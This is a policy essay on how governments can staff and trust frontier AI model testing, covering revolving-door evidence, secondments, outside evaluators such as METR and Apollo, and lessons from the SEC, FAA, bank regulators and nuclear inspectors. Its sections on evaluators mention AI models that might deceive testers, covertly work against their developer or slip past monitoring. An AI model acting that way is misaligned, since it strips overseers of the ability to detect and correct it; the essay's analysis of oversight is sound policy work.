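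AI testers resemble both groups. Breaking a famous model's safeguards can show future employers a tester's skill, provided the agency publishes the result. CAISI removed much of that reward when it stopped publishing in June 2026. Because so few companies work at the frontier, almost every tester will examine the work of a possible employer, as the patent examiners did.

Research on whole agencies is also mixed. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) traced the careers of people who headed 50 US agencies between 2000 and 2022. Those who came from the private sector and returned to it issued more rules and enforced them more strictly. But Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* reports that agencies whose staff have strong incentives to move to industry issue 51 percent fewer regulations than others. The results may differ because agency heads get public credit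 for big cases, while junior officials' work is visible mainly to the companies concerned. Neither study shows whether the rules were any good, and officials who plan to sell advice on complicated rules have a reason to write them.

### Loyalty to the last employer

A recruit from an AI company also has ties to their former employer. The closest evidence on such ties comes from the SEC accountants who check companies' financial statements. Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, collected the work histories of more than 250 of these accountants and the outcomes of over 19,000 reviews. Most of the accountants had worked for Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC, the four firms that audit most public companies.

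The researchers studied statements that companies later had to correct, so they knew each contained an error. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports that review teams caught the error 32 percent of the time if no member had worked for the company's auditor, and 16 to 19 percent of the time if one had. The 2024 version of the study put the difference at about 30 percent, which is smaller than these figures imply but still large.

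McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* points out that the reviewers had no financial stake in the companies and no continuing relationship with them or their auditors. Yet they asked fewer questions about the accounts that turned out to be wrong and accepted the companies' answers more readily. Toynbee suspects they did so unconsciously. The effect was strongest in their first three to five years at the SEC and weaker among people who had worked elsewhere in between. Making recruits sell their shares would not remove this kind of bias.

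In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't. This may be because a lawyer already knows what the company is accused of by the time the SEC files a case, whereas someone reviewing accounts has to notice that something is wrong. Testing a model is more like reviewing accounts, because a tester who doesn't think of an attack leaves no record of having missed it.

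Agencies can keep hiring from industry if they assign recruits to companies other than their former employers. About three-quarters of the SEC's reviewers had worked for one of the four big firms, so many of the teams that did better probably included people from a different big firm. Someone from Deloitte can review KPMG's clients. If an agency tests equal numbers of models from four developers, a permanent recruit from one of them can still work on three-quarters of the models. The SEC seems to avoid assigning reviewers to their former firm's clients only in their first year, when the chance of such an assignment is 3 percent. In the second year it rises to 25 percent.

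### Limits on leaving

US law makes officials step aside from a case while they negotiate for a job, and it bars former officials from representing clients in matters they handled in office. It also imposes cooling-off periods on senior officials, as Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains. But when Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined a law firm, he was barred only from appearing before the SEC for a year and could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. An AI company might want such advice from a former government tester, who knows what the government looks for and what it overlooks.

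Von Knebel recommends that regulators wait at least two years before working for a company they oversaw. That would be expensive for AI engineers. A tester who earns AISI's top ordinary salary of about $195,000 but could otherwise earn Thomas's benchmark of $1 million would lose about $800,000 for each year she waited. Even if the ban covered only the companies whose models she had tested, that might be all of them after a few years. The government could pay her salary for the two years, which would cost about $390,000, but many engineers would still prefer not to sit idle.

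Higher public pay can make the problem worse. Some US restrictions apply only above a salary threshold, which ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) gives as $172,400 in 2021. An agency that raises salaries to attract engineers will push more of them over it.

There is some evidence that strict limits on later jobs deter recruits. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer new candidates stood for election when US states restricted the jobs that legislators could take after leaving office. This evidence concerns politicians, but engineers with offers from AI companies probably have better alternatives, so limits might deter them more. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against concluding that patent examiners should face a cooling-off period, even though their own findings seem to make a clear case for one.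 The prospect of a private job may attract talented people to the patent office and make them work harder there.

A rule on whether officials can join companies they regulated can also depend on what they decided. In the theoretical model in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023), this usually works better than a complete ban. For example, a government might stop a tester from joining a company whose model she had just cleared, but let her join one whose model she had failed. That would give her a reason to fail good models, so the agency would need a second tester to repeat some of her work.

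### A year on loan to a model-testing team

An engineer at a frontier developer joins a government team for a year. The team tests whether models from her company and three competitors give novices substantial help in making biological weapons. She will return to her company when the year is over.

A specialist hired or borrowed from an AI company can safely build testing tools, try them on other organisations' open-weight models, and teach her colleagues how to draw out what a model can do. She can also explain how a company's own tests tend to go wrong. Her colleagues can check all of this by rerunning the tools without her.

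A staff member borrowed from an AI company should not test her employer's models. She should not test competitors' unreleased models either, because her employer could use the secrets she would learn and would gain if a competitor's release were late. She therefore has no unreleased commercial model to test, whereas a permanent recruit can work on three-quarters of them. She should also stay out of decisions on releases and penalties.

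The pass mark is harder because it affects every company, including the engineer's own. Tax policy provides a warning. According to a New York Times report cited by the McCombs School of Business, lawyers from the big accounting firms joined the US Treasury, drafted rules that benefited their clients, and then returned to their old firms with promotions. The engineer knows how much a model's score depends on the tester's effort, which the officials who considered "twice as many steps" badly needed to hear. She can explain this in a signed note that names her employer and stays on file at the agency, but other people should draft the rule and choose the pass mark.

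A borrowed employee's shares in her company create a separate problem. If she owns $2 million of shares and another $500,000 vest (become hers) during the year, a 10 percent fall in the company's value costs her $250,000, which is more than AISI's top ordinary annual salary. She could sell the shares she already owns, as AISI's chair did, but not those that haven't vested. Her company could replace those with a fixed sum in cash. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety, left two months before any of his equity vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation.

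An engineer who plans to return to her AI company still has a financial interest in it, even if she sells all her shares. Under section 208 of the US criminal code, the financial interests of an official's employer count as the official's own, and so do those of a company that has agreed to employ the official later. Without a waiver, she would have to stay out of cases that directly affected her company.

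She also knows things that she must keep from each side. She owes her company confidentiality, so the agency should send the company a formal request if it wants to know what the company's next model can do, rather than ask her informally. A formal request creates a record and obliges the company to answer accurately. She should never see the final questions of a held-out test. If she does, the agency has to replace them before it tests her company's next model. She will still return to her company knowing how thoroughly the team searches and which dangers it cannot yet test for, and no agreement can make her forget. Her company could at least promise to keep her off its dealings with the agency for two years.

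How much expertise the agency keeps after she leaves depends on how it used her. Von Knebel recommends giving every secondment explicit goals for passing on knowledge. Two permanent testers could work beside her for six months, then run the tests while she watches, and finally test an open-weight model without her. If their results match hers, the agency has kept the skill. If both stay for three more years, the agency gets six years of work from testers trained during a one-year loan.

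If an engineer borrowed from an AI company did all the difficult testing herself, the agency would have some good results but would need to borrow another engineer when she left. Even well-trained agency staff will fall behind unless they keep practising on new models.

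## Whether outside evaluators see enough and stay independent

Independent evaluators get this practice because several developers let them work on unreleased models. A government could use the skills of METR and a few similar organisations without borrowing staff from an AI company. But an evaluator's report helps officials only if the evaluator saw enough to discover whether the company was wrong, and could say so without losing money or access.

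### What each kind of access reveals

Anyone with an account can test a released model. In the biological-weapons example, an outsider could ask for forbidden instructions and record how often the model refuses. This test wouldn't show what the model can do with its safeguards off, or anything about models that only employees use. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can rarely tell from these how a company ran its own tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

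Evaluators with deeper technical access can test a version of the model without safeguards, compare copies saved at different stages of training, and examine the training data. These checks help answer questions that talking to the finished model cannot settle, such as whether training rewarded it for deceiving testers.

Evaluators can learn from internal documents and staff how a company uses a model and whether its safeguards were running. A blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed that its classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. Someone who tested the classifiers only while they were working would have missed the gap.

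Preparing records for an outsider can uncover a problem. Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins, but by July 2026 a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts had found only three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

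Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. A first-level audit mainly covers one system, while a second-level audit covers the whole company, uses more non-public information and takes less on trust. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. In January 2026 the best audits reached only the first level. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the two highest levels, so governments can't get one that rules out significant deception.

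The proposal's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would gain work if companies needed more audits. That is a reason to examine their recommendations carefully, though they also admit to limits that don't make evaluators look good. They want each audit to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them fails.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims

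METR's October 2026 review depended heavily on one such assumption. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to July. On misalignment, it argues that the models probably did not have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if the company was wrong. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report.

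Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one, and called their review relatively lightweight.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. The review's conclusion about July was a poor guide to the risk in October, because Anthropic had already trained stronger models by the time it was published.

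Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A "low" rating gives officials little reassurance if the assessment would probably produce the same rating when the risk was higher. The withheld examples also led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

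Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but a government can't count on every company to do the same. If a company used its veto, officials might never learn that a review existed.

For its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR saw far more and could publish far less. It explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what it meant. More access can't give evaluators an answer that the company doesn't have. Readers were in a worse position because they couldn't see the redacted evidence. One sceptic wrote that the assessment "is missing too much", according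 to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and METR's own Ajeya Cotra called for far more concrete evidence.

### The companies' terms

Anthropic has since improved its terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-person METR team. The team has company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic staff may share information with its members much as they would with a colleague. The team still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can no longer veto what the team publishes, though it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

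CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. But those secrets can be essential to judging a model's risks.

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's employee-level access for outside evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16, but in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that these fall well short of the promise. The agreements are for brief pilots without access to the company's internal chat, and none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

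| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October review of Anthropic | Misalignment section of the risk report | Internal version of the report | Veto and redaction |
| METR team inside Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Employee-like, for six people | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the risk report | Narrowly limited | Approval needed |
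| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Selected models, training data and records, for four months | Redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and test results, for six weeks | No public results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also limits what Apollo may publish from conversations with staff. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must be able to establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from having a careless remark treated as fact, and a formal confirmation is harder to disown later. But OpenAI can also refuse to confirm an awkward statement, although Apollo can then report the refusal.

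Employees may not speak freely to outside evaluators. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, the researchers' former colleagues now have a reason to say less. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

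An evaluator that works with several developers, as AISI does, can compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their companies.

### What outsiders can do with published data

Outsiders can sometimes produce new knowledge without entering a company. Cotra and her METR colleague Denain used only OpenAI's published record to show that its pretraining loss had begun to fall about seven times faster.

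The acceleration is surprising because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. Under these laws, each doubling of computing power removes a roughly fixed proportion of the loss that training can still remove. If that proportion is 5 percent, the first doubling cuts this part of the loss by 0.05, from 1 to 0.95, but the tenth cuts it by only about 0.03. Steady growth in computing power should therefore bring smaller and smaller gains. A sevenfold acceleration needs another explanation, such as better training methods or a sudden jump in computing power, and the loss record alone does not show which is right.

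Outsiders can repeat METR's calculation but not OpenAI's measurements, because the company tested its models on its own code. Even so, one disclosure let outsiders examine a trend they could not have found by using the company's products. Anthropic's redactions prevent a similar check. In November, another OpenAI study found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a measure similar to the one that had roughly doubled at Anthropic. Readers can't tell how much of the difference is real without the redacted evidence.

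### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An evaluator with excellent access may still write a lenient report to please the client who pays for it. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires many of its more polluting plants to have a private firm audit them each year and send the results to the regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

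In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Over two years they studied 473 plants, randomly assigning 233 to the new system and leaving the rest under the old one. Plants in the new system could not choose their auditors. Instead, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

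Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air), when 59 percent did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing acceptable numbers rather than measuring badly.

Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some of them also audited plants under the old system during the same period and were less honest there, so the difference came from the incentives, not from more honest auditors. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

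The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller benefit.

### How much of this would work for AI

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. At Thomas's benchmark salary of $1 million, a permanent team of six would cost $6 million a year, and teams at five developers would cost $30 million. Developers could pay this through a levy without choosing who received it. The fund's managers would have power over the evaluators, so the fund would need rules to stop them from punishing evaluators for an unwelcome report.

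Random assignment suits a market with hundreds of plants and many auditors. If only four organisations can assess a frontier model, and two have a conflict of interest with its developer, only two are left to draw from. A newly assigned evaluator would also need time to learn the company's systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on a single assessment. An agency could instead choose an evaluator for each developer and fix the appointment for several years. The developer could not choose a lenient evaluator or dismiss a strict one, and the evaluator would keep what it had learned. However, a poorly chosen evaluator would also stay in place longer.

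Repeating measurements works well for pollution because two competent people measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. A second AI team could rerun a test on the same saved version of a model, and would probably catch a first team that had made up its result. But if the second team found more dangerous abilities, that could be because the first was careless or because the second tried harder. The broad judgement that a risk is "low" is even harder to check.

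The agency could partly solve this by hiding a known flaw in a model and asking evaluators to examine it. Any evaluator that missed the flaw would have a real weakness. The agency could reward those that found it, though they might still miss a subtler flaw that nobody had planted. Paying for every flaw reported in an ordinary model would be a mistake, because it would encourage long lists of trivial ones.

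Honest reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. The Gujarat regulator could punish plants that broke pollution limits, which gave the plants a reason to clean up once the auditors stopped lying. METR can't stop Anthropic from using a model, even if METR finds serious problems with it.

### Ties other than money

METR takes no money from AI laboratories, so a central fund would not remove the ties its critics worry about. One co-author of its November assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require anyone in that situation to withdraw from the work. None of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time, but METR acknowledged in May that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

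SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, which would generally treat having lived with or dated someone at the audited company as a conflict. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, used to work at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. Anyone can check Cotra's calculation about OpenAI's loss data, so the marriage matters less there than it would for a judgement based on secret evidence.

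METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that these ties have not made it a mouthpiece, but they could still influence it in subtler ways. The SEC accountants who reviewed companies audited by their former employers asked fewer questions, probably without realising it. Excluding everyone with a close tie would rule out much of the available talent because the field is so small. A four-person team loses a quarter of its capacity if one member has to withdraw, and SE Gyges already considers METR understaffed. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between companies and auditors in either direction, which would also shrink the pool of evaluators.

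Commercial ties can be harder to manage. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help the company's researchers improve them. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire rejected the idea. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, though it may do valuable safety work.

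Access also makes evaluators dependent on the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists financial and operational independence from the company among the conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator must meet. But a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its computers and with its permission can't be fully operationally independent. An evaluator that fears losing this access may soften a report even if the company never threatens to withdraw it.

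A law could remove much of this pressure by giving evaluators a right of access, as the FRONTIER Act would for licensed verifiers. Such a law could also guarantee the terms that METR proposed in October: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Developers would then have to give access to people they had not chosen, and each additional person who knows their secrets could leak them. Security checks would reduce that risk but take time.

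Someone would also have to watch the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could withdraw a careless evaluator's accreditation, and government would have the final say over its standards. To do the job well, it would need access to the evaluators' confidential evidence and staff who understood it, whom it would have to recruit from the same small pool.

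Brundage and colleagues would also let regulators see some audit reports in full, while the public reads a redacted version. This would help only officials who could interpret the evidence. METR's November assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and a regulator with the legal power to demand documents could use that table as a list of what to ask for.

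## What happened when other regulators relied on industry's experts

Regulators of aircraft, banks and nuclear reactors have also had to oversee companies that knew more than they did. Aviation officials let manufacturers' employees certify designs. Bank supervisors let banks measure their own risks. The American nuclear regulator kept its powers and stationed inspectors at the plants, while the industry also set up its own watchdog.

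### Boeing employees acting for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner, but it does not have enough engineers to check each part. In early 2020, its certification service had about 1,340 staff, while roughly 7,500 people outside the agency had permission to act on its behalf. About 1,400 of them worked in a unit at Boeing. Boeing pays the unit's members, but they represent the FAA when they check a design against the rules.

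The FAA aims to delegate routine work and keep its own engineers for features that are new or dangerous, but it often learns from the manufacturer which features those are. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91.

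The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

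In a 2012 simulator test, six years before the first crash, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test. No rule required them to tell the agency, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did. In 2013, other Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan.

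At first, the FAA reserved approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS for its own engineers. It handed approval of one to Boeing's unit in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, just after rejecting a version that needed corrections. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS to act at lower speeds and to move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Within hours of approving that change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. In practice, Boeing had authority over MCAS even though the FAA kept formal authority over the aircraft throughout.

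Boeing replies that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS and described it as new. This is partly true. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that separate groups within the FAA had received fragments of information about MCAS, so nobody there understood the whole system. More disclosure might have achieved little unless one FAA engineer had been responsible for combining the information.

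In the House report, the committee's Democratic staff blamed regulatory capture. The Department of Transportation's inspector general was more restrained, finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Better compliance with that process would therefore not have been enough to catch the flaw.

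The inspector general also found that Boeing's unit was not independent enough. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from an engineer whose job was to prepare engines for tests and then conduct the same tests for the FAA. How much such pressure contributed to the crashes is less clear. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the inspector general found undue pressure at Boeing while the FAA was certifying the MAX, but that none of the cases directly concerned that aircraft.

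According to the House report, FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, for instance over lightning protection on the 787. An AI agency that hires good testers could have the same problem if its managers can overrule them without explanation.

Delegation also has serious defenders. FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that a committee of outside experts warned against dismantling the process and credited it with helping to make American aviation the safest in the world. Only one passenger died on a US airline between 2010 and 2018, but that count leaves out both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

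### What Congress changed

Before the crashes, Congress had mostly tried to make certification faster. Afterward, it turned its attention to safety and oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. Before delegating certification of critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It must also approve each member of units like Boeing's, and company managers who interfere with those members can face penalties.

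These changes fairly directly address what went wrong with MCAS, but they did not remove the conflict of interest. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that unit members could still face retaliation under Boeing's new structure. The inspector general lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one on how the FAA should treat new technology in an old aircraft model.

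Boeing has regained some of the authority it lost. Each new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery, and the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) began to let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks with the agency. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that an eight-month review found the two sides' results comparable. Boeing regained full power to issue them on July 20, 2026, which Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) calls crucial to Boeing's plans to build more aircraft. The FAA says it had already renewed Boeing's wider authorisation in May 2025, for three years.

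Alternating weeks was a sensible way to decide whether to trust Boeing again, but it was possible only because the FAA had inspectors who could do the same job. The certificates also cover individual aircraft, not the design, as Airways Magazine notes. Checking that one more aircraft matches an approved design is routine work, and the results are easy to compare. The FAA could not have tested Boeing's judgement of MCAS this way, because there was only one MCAS to approve.

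### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank supervisors can't examine every loan, so they make each bank fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, banks sorted their assets into a few broad groups and held capital equal to a fixed percentage of each group. A bank could therefore choose the riskiest loans in a group and earn more interest without holding more capital.

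Basel II, introduced in 2007, let banks use their own knowledge of their borrowers. A bank's model estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve each model. Banks had to show that they had already used it for at least three years, and they had to check it against actual defaults every year. This was closer oversight than MCAS received. But many banks had more than 100 models, which together had thousands of parameters, and no supervisor could know them as well as the banks did.

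Germany's banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, which created a natural experiment. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) looked at firms that had borrowed from two banks, one that had already moved its loan and one still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of default, but only the first could reduce its capital requirement with a low estimate.

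Banks whose estimates affected their required capital put a firm's chance of default 22 to 29 percent lower than banks whose estimates didn't, for the same firm in the same year. If the estimate that didn't affect capital was 1 percent, the one that did would typically be between 0.71 and 0.78 percent. This lowered the required capital for a typical firm by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Behn and colleagues also compared the models' estimates with actual defaults. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent. That figure partly reflects a recession during the study period, but the recession can't explain why two banks gave different estimates for the same firm.

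The banks seem to have known that the loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on loans under the new system even though their models rated the borrowers as safer. The gap between estimated and actual defaults was widest where a low estimate saved the most capital, and banks that were short of capital reported lower estimates than others. Yet Behn and colleagues do not accuse anyone of fraud. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when the rules changed, but their models got worse at judging new loans, perhaps because staff had less reason to record bad news about a borrower. An AI developer's safety tests could also become less reliable without anyone falsifying results, if a bad result delayed a release.

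Encouragingly, the bias was smaller for the few firms that also had a credit rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were reluctant to report a low risk when a supervisor could easily compare their estimate with the agency's.

The banks that used their own models also increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others. The extra lending may have helped the economy, but the study does not compare any benefit with the added risk to the banks.

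### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed to limit how much a bank could gain from its models. A bank may still use them, but its total capital requirement can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard formula would give. If the formula gives €100 million, a bank whose models give €50 million must hold €72.5 million. The European Union is phasing in this floor between 2025 and 2030.

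To enforce this floor, supervisors need only a crude formula that the banks did not write. They don't have to find the error in any model. This is a practical version of the floor in the worked example.

The floor also forces a bank whose loans really are very safe to hold more capital than it needs. The bank may respond by making riskier loans, since these would not raise its requirement until the amount calculated by its models reached the floor. And because the floor applies to the bank's total, a bank can still understate the risk of some loans if its models are cautious about others.

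An AI regulator could set a similar floor by requiring certain safeguards for every model above a given level of capability. For example, every such model might have to screen requests about dangerous pathogens. The developer could add stronger measures but could not use its own evidence that the model was safe to justify removing the basic ones. Officials would have to update the list as models changed, and a safeguard that suited one model might be useless on another.

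### Inspectors at the reactor

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and its operators had at first made a similar mistake. They recovered in time. The industry and its regulator now had the knowledge to prevent the later accident, but neither got an effective warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

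The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had begun stationing inspectors at some plants before the accident, and afterward it put at least two at every plant. These resident inspectors live nearby, work only at that plant, and can enter the control room, read records and attend meetings without an appointment. They report what they find, and the NRC decides on fines and orders. The NRC thus gained daily knowledge of each plant without giving the industry any of the agency's powers. Two inspectors at each of the 54 plants would be 108 people, fewer than a tenth of the number in Boeing's unit.

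A resident inspector may come to see the plant's staff as colleagues, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited a posting to seven years. As a result, each plant regularly loses an inspector who knows it well. Replacing a plant's two inspectors at different times reduces the loss, because the one who remains can teach the newcomer.

Inspectors stationed at a plant do not always understand what they see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The resident inspectors had known about some of the signs, such as filters that kept clogging with rust, but had not realised what they meant. The NRC had also wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 and had the power to close it, but let it run until mid-February. The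 agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced this decision.

### The industry's own inspectors

In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO's teams, which include engineers borrowed from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO also collects reports of faults, such as stuck valves, and passes them to all its members.

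INPO has no legal power to fine a company or close a plant, so it relies on embarrassment and money. It does not publish its grades, but chief executives learn them in front of one another, and the industry's insurer charges less to insure plants with good grades. The NRC can read INPO's reports, but the public cannot. This confidentiality encourages staff to admit mistakes, but it also prevents the public from judging INPO's work.

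The plants' record since then has been good. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, while emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules and changes in the electricity market gave owners more reason to keep their plants running.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's criticism had little effect until the NRC intervened. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote to the company that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's top executives soon left.

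Several conditions helped INPO. The companies sold electricity in separate regions, mostly as monopolies, so they could share safety knowledge without helping a competitor. Many of their managers had served in the nuclear navy and had similar ideas about discipline. Above all, executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country, and they came to describe themselves as hostages of each other.

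### What carries over to AI

| | Airliners | Banks' risk models | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Five years from application to approval for the 737 MAX | At least three years of use before approval | Reactors run for decades | New models every few months |
| Number of companies | One US maker of large airliners | 45 German banks with their own models | Dozens of owners when INPO began | Three to six in the United States |
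| Agreed measurements | Detailed design standards | Actual defaults | Shutdowns, leaks and radiation | Few, and they change quickly |
| Effect of one company's accident on the others | A rival may gain customers | Panic may spread | Every plant may close | Uncertain |

AI changes much faster than any of these industries. The FAA lost track of the MCAS redesign during a five-year project, and an AI developer can change a model's safeguards in a week. An AI agency that delegates a safety assessment should therefore take it back automatically when the model changes in an important way, and the company should not be the only one to decide which changes are important. A simple trigger, such as a model being allowed to do something that previously needed a person's approval, would work better than asking the company whether a change is significant. A similar trigger would have sent the MCAS redesign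 back to the FAA.

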